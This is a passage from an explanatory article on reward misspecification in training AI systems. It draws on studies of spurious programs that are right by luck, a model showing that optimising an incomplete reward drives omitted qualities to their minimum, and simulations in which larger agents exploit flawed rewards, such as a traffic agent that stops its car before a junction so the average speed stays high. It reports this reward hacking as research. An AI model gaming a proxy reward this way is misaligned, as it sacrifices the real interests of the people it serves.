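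An all-or-nothing reward can't distinguish between these programs, because each one meets the only condition it checks. Agarwal and colleagues measured the effect in a simpler task, where a blind agent has to follow written directions through a maze full of traps. They gave every agent a correct path for each training maze, so none had to find one by exploring. For some agents, they added paths that reached the goal without following the directions. All the agents solved nearly every training maze. In new mazes, agents trained only on correct paths succeeded 92.6% of the time, compared with 69.8% for those trained on the mixture.

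Their remedy is an *auxiliary reward* that ranks the successful attempts. It adds up weighted features of an attempt, such as a program's length or how many of its terms match the question, and it is zero for any attempt that fails. The weights come from a loop:

1. The policy takes one training step using the current auxiliary reward.
2. The updated policy tries a separate set of problems, which the software scores with the plain 0-or-1 reward.
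3. The software adjusts the weights in the direction that would have improved that score.

This works because a program that is right by luck on one table will probably be wrong on others. If the weights favour such programs, the score on the separate problems falls. For the table questions, the learned reward gave higher scores to shorter programs that used more of the question's terms.

The gains were modest. In new mazes, success rose from 69.8% to 74.5%, about a fifth of the way to the result for correct paths alone. It rose more, from 73% to 83%, in the mazes used to set the weights, so part of what the reward learned was specific to those mazes. These are the percentages of table questions answered correctly on two benchmarks:

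| Method | WikiTableQuestions | WikiSQL |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier method | 42.9 | 72.4 |
| With better exploration | 43.3 | 74.2 |
| With better exploration and auxiliary reward | 44.1 | 74.8 |

Exploration accounted for three quarters of the improvement on WikiSQL, and the auxiliary reward accounted for two thirds on WikiTableQuestions. Both tests count right answers, so they don't directly measure how many programs reached the right answer for the right reason.

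A more direct remedy is to test each program on several inputs. Agarwal and colleagues note that accidental success is a smaller problem in tasks with such tests. A second medal table, with different winners for gold and silver, would have exposed both wrong programs.

### Why omitted qualities get worse

Leaving a quality out of the reward removes the incentive to improve it, but doesn't by itself explain why it would decline. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) offers a mathematical explanation. In its model, people value more of each of several attributes of the world. All the attributes draw on limited resources, and the reward covers only some of the attributes.

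Their example is a website that recommends content. People value advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the total value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100, which represents users' limited attention. The designer rewards only revenue and engagement, because the other two are harder to measure. Suppose the site starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 units each of diversity and well-being, and that no amount can fall below zero:

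| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Reward | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first, total value rises with the reward because the site starts with too little revenue and engagement. After the second row, the omitted attributes lose more value than the rewarded ones gain. Total value falls by almost 2 points as the reward rises by its last 0.14 points.

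As long as an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the system can reduce it and use the freed resources to increase a rewarded one. So if the system settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. This is true for any reward that increases with each attribute it covers, however the designer weights them.

The harm depends on how low the omitted attributes can go. In the example, they cannot go below zero, so the total never falls below 14.14. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the total can fall below any given level under two conditions. Pushing any attribute far enough must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The first condition tends to hold when each further gain in an attribute is worth less or requires more resources.

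The theory assumes that training continues until the reward is fully optimized, which rarely happens with language models. A policy stopped early may still be in the part of the table where the total rises. This could explain why an incomplete rubric improved writing, although nobody has tested this.

### Holding the rest constant, or changing the list

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse three remedies. The simplest is to forbid the system from changing any omitted attribute, so that every gain in reward is a real gain. In the website example, this keeps diversity and well-being at 7, which leaves no resources for improving anything else, so the total stays at 16. This remedy is also hard to apply, because nobody has written down the long list of things the system would have to leave unchanged.

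A crude version of this remedy in language-model training is a penalty for drifting from the original model. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested such a penalty, which restored appropriateness only when it was so strong that the model hardly learned anything.

Another remedy is to change the reward as the work proceeds. At regular intervals, a person chooses the attributes that currently add the most value for the resources they use. On the website, these are revenue and engagement at first. The person stops the system when all four amounts reach 5, for a total of 20. The guarantee requires a system that doesn't waste resources and works slowly enough for the person to react. If the system might waste resources, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. The person must also be able to judge the omitted attributes, even if they are too difficult to put into a reward.

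The third remedy combines the other two. The reward covers the attributes that currently matter most and least relative to the resources they use, and everything else stays fixed. On the website, the system would first trade diversity for revenue until both are at 5, then do the same with well-being and engagement. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure converges to the best possible state.

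Some recent rubric methods resemble the second remedy. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria during training in response to the policy's errors and reweights groups of criteria. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair a rubric's defects before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly removes some of the criteria at each training step, so that the policy is less able to adapt to one judge's preferences. That may help with grading errors, but it can't add a criterion missing from the rubric.

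### Wrong weights, wrong measures and wrong scope

Leaving out a term is only one way to misspecify a reward. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, compared several kinds in four simulations: road traffic, a government's response to COVID, insulin dosing for diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote a "true" reward for each simulation and nine flawed versions, trained agents on the flawed versions, and measured the true reward:

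| Type of flaw | Example from traffic | Versions tested | True reward fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | Lane changes cost too little | 4 | 1 |
| Wrong measure | Average speed replaces commuting time | 4 | 3 |
| Wrong scope | Speed counts only near a junction | 1 | 1 |

Two of the wrong measures leave out a cost entirely, one the political cost of COVID restrictions and the other the cost of diabetes treatment. The true reward fell in both cases. Nine versions are too few to establish that wrong weights are usually safer, and the outcome depends on how wrong the weights are.

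To find out whether more capable agents did worse, Pan and colleagues made the agents' networks between a hundred and ten thousand times larger. The larger networks usually earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one. In the traffic simulation, where the agent controls a car joining a busy road, small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Large networks instead learned to stop the car before the junction. The average speed stayed high because most cars were already on the main road, but the passengers in the stopped car never arrived.

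In four of the five harmful cases, the true reward dropped suddenly once the network passed a certain size. A designer who tested only smaller networks would have had little warning.

More capable agents sometimes did better, however. In one version of Riverraid, the flawed reward encouraged surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Agents with larger networks flew better and survived longer, so they passed more checkpoints and scored more points. In another version, where the flawed reward gave too little weight to smooth movement, the true reward rose early in training and then fell, as the total value does in the website example.

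Larger models did not do worse in the rubric experiments either. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical training with the weak grader on 14B and 32B models. As with the 7B model, the share of newly credited criteria that the panel rejected began near 39% and rose by about 25 points. These models span a much narrower range of sizes than those in the simulations, so a sudden change like the one in the traffic simulation could easily fall outside it.
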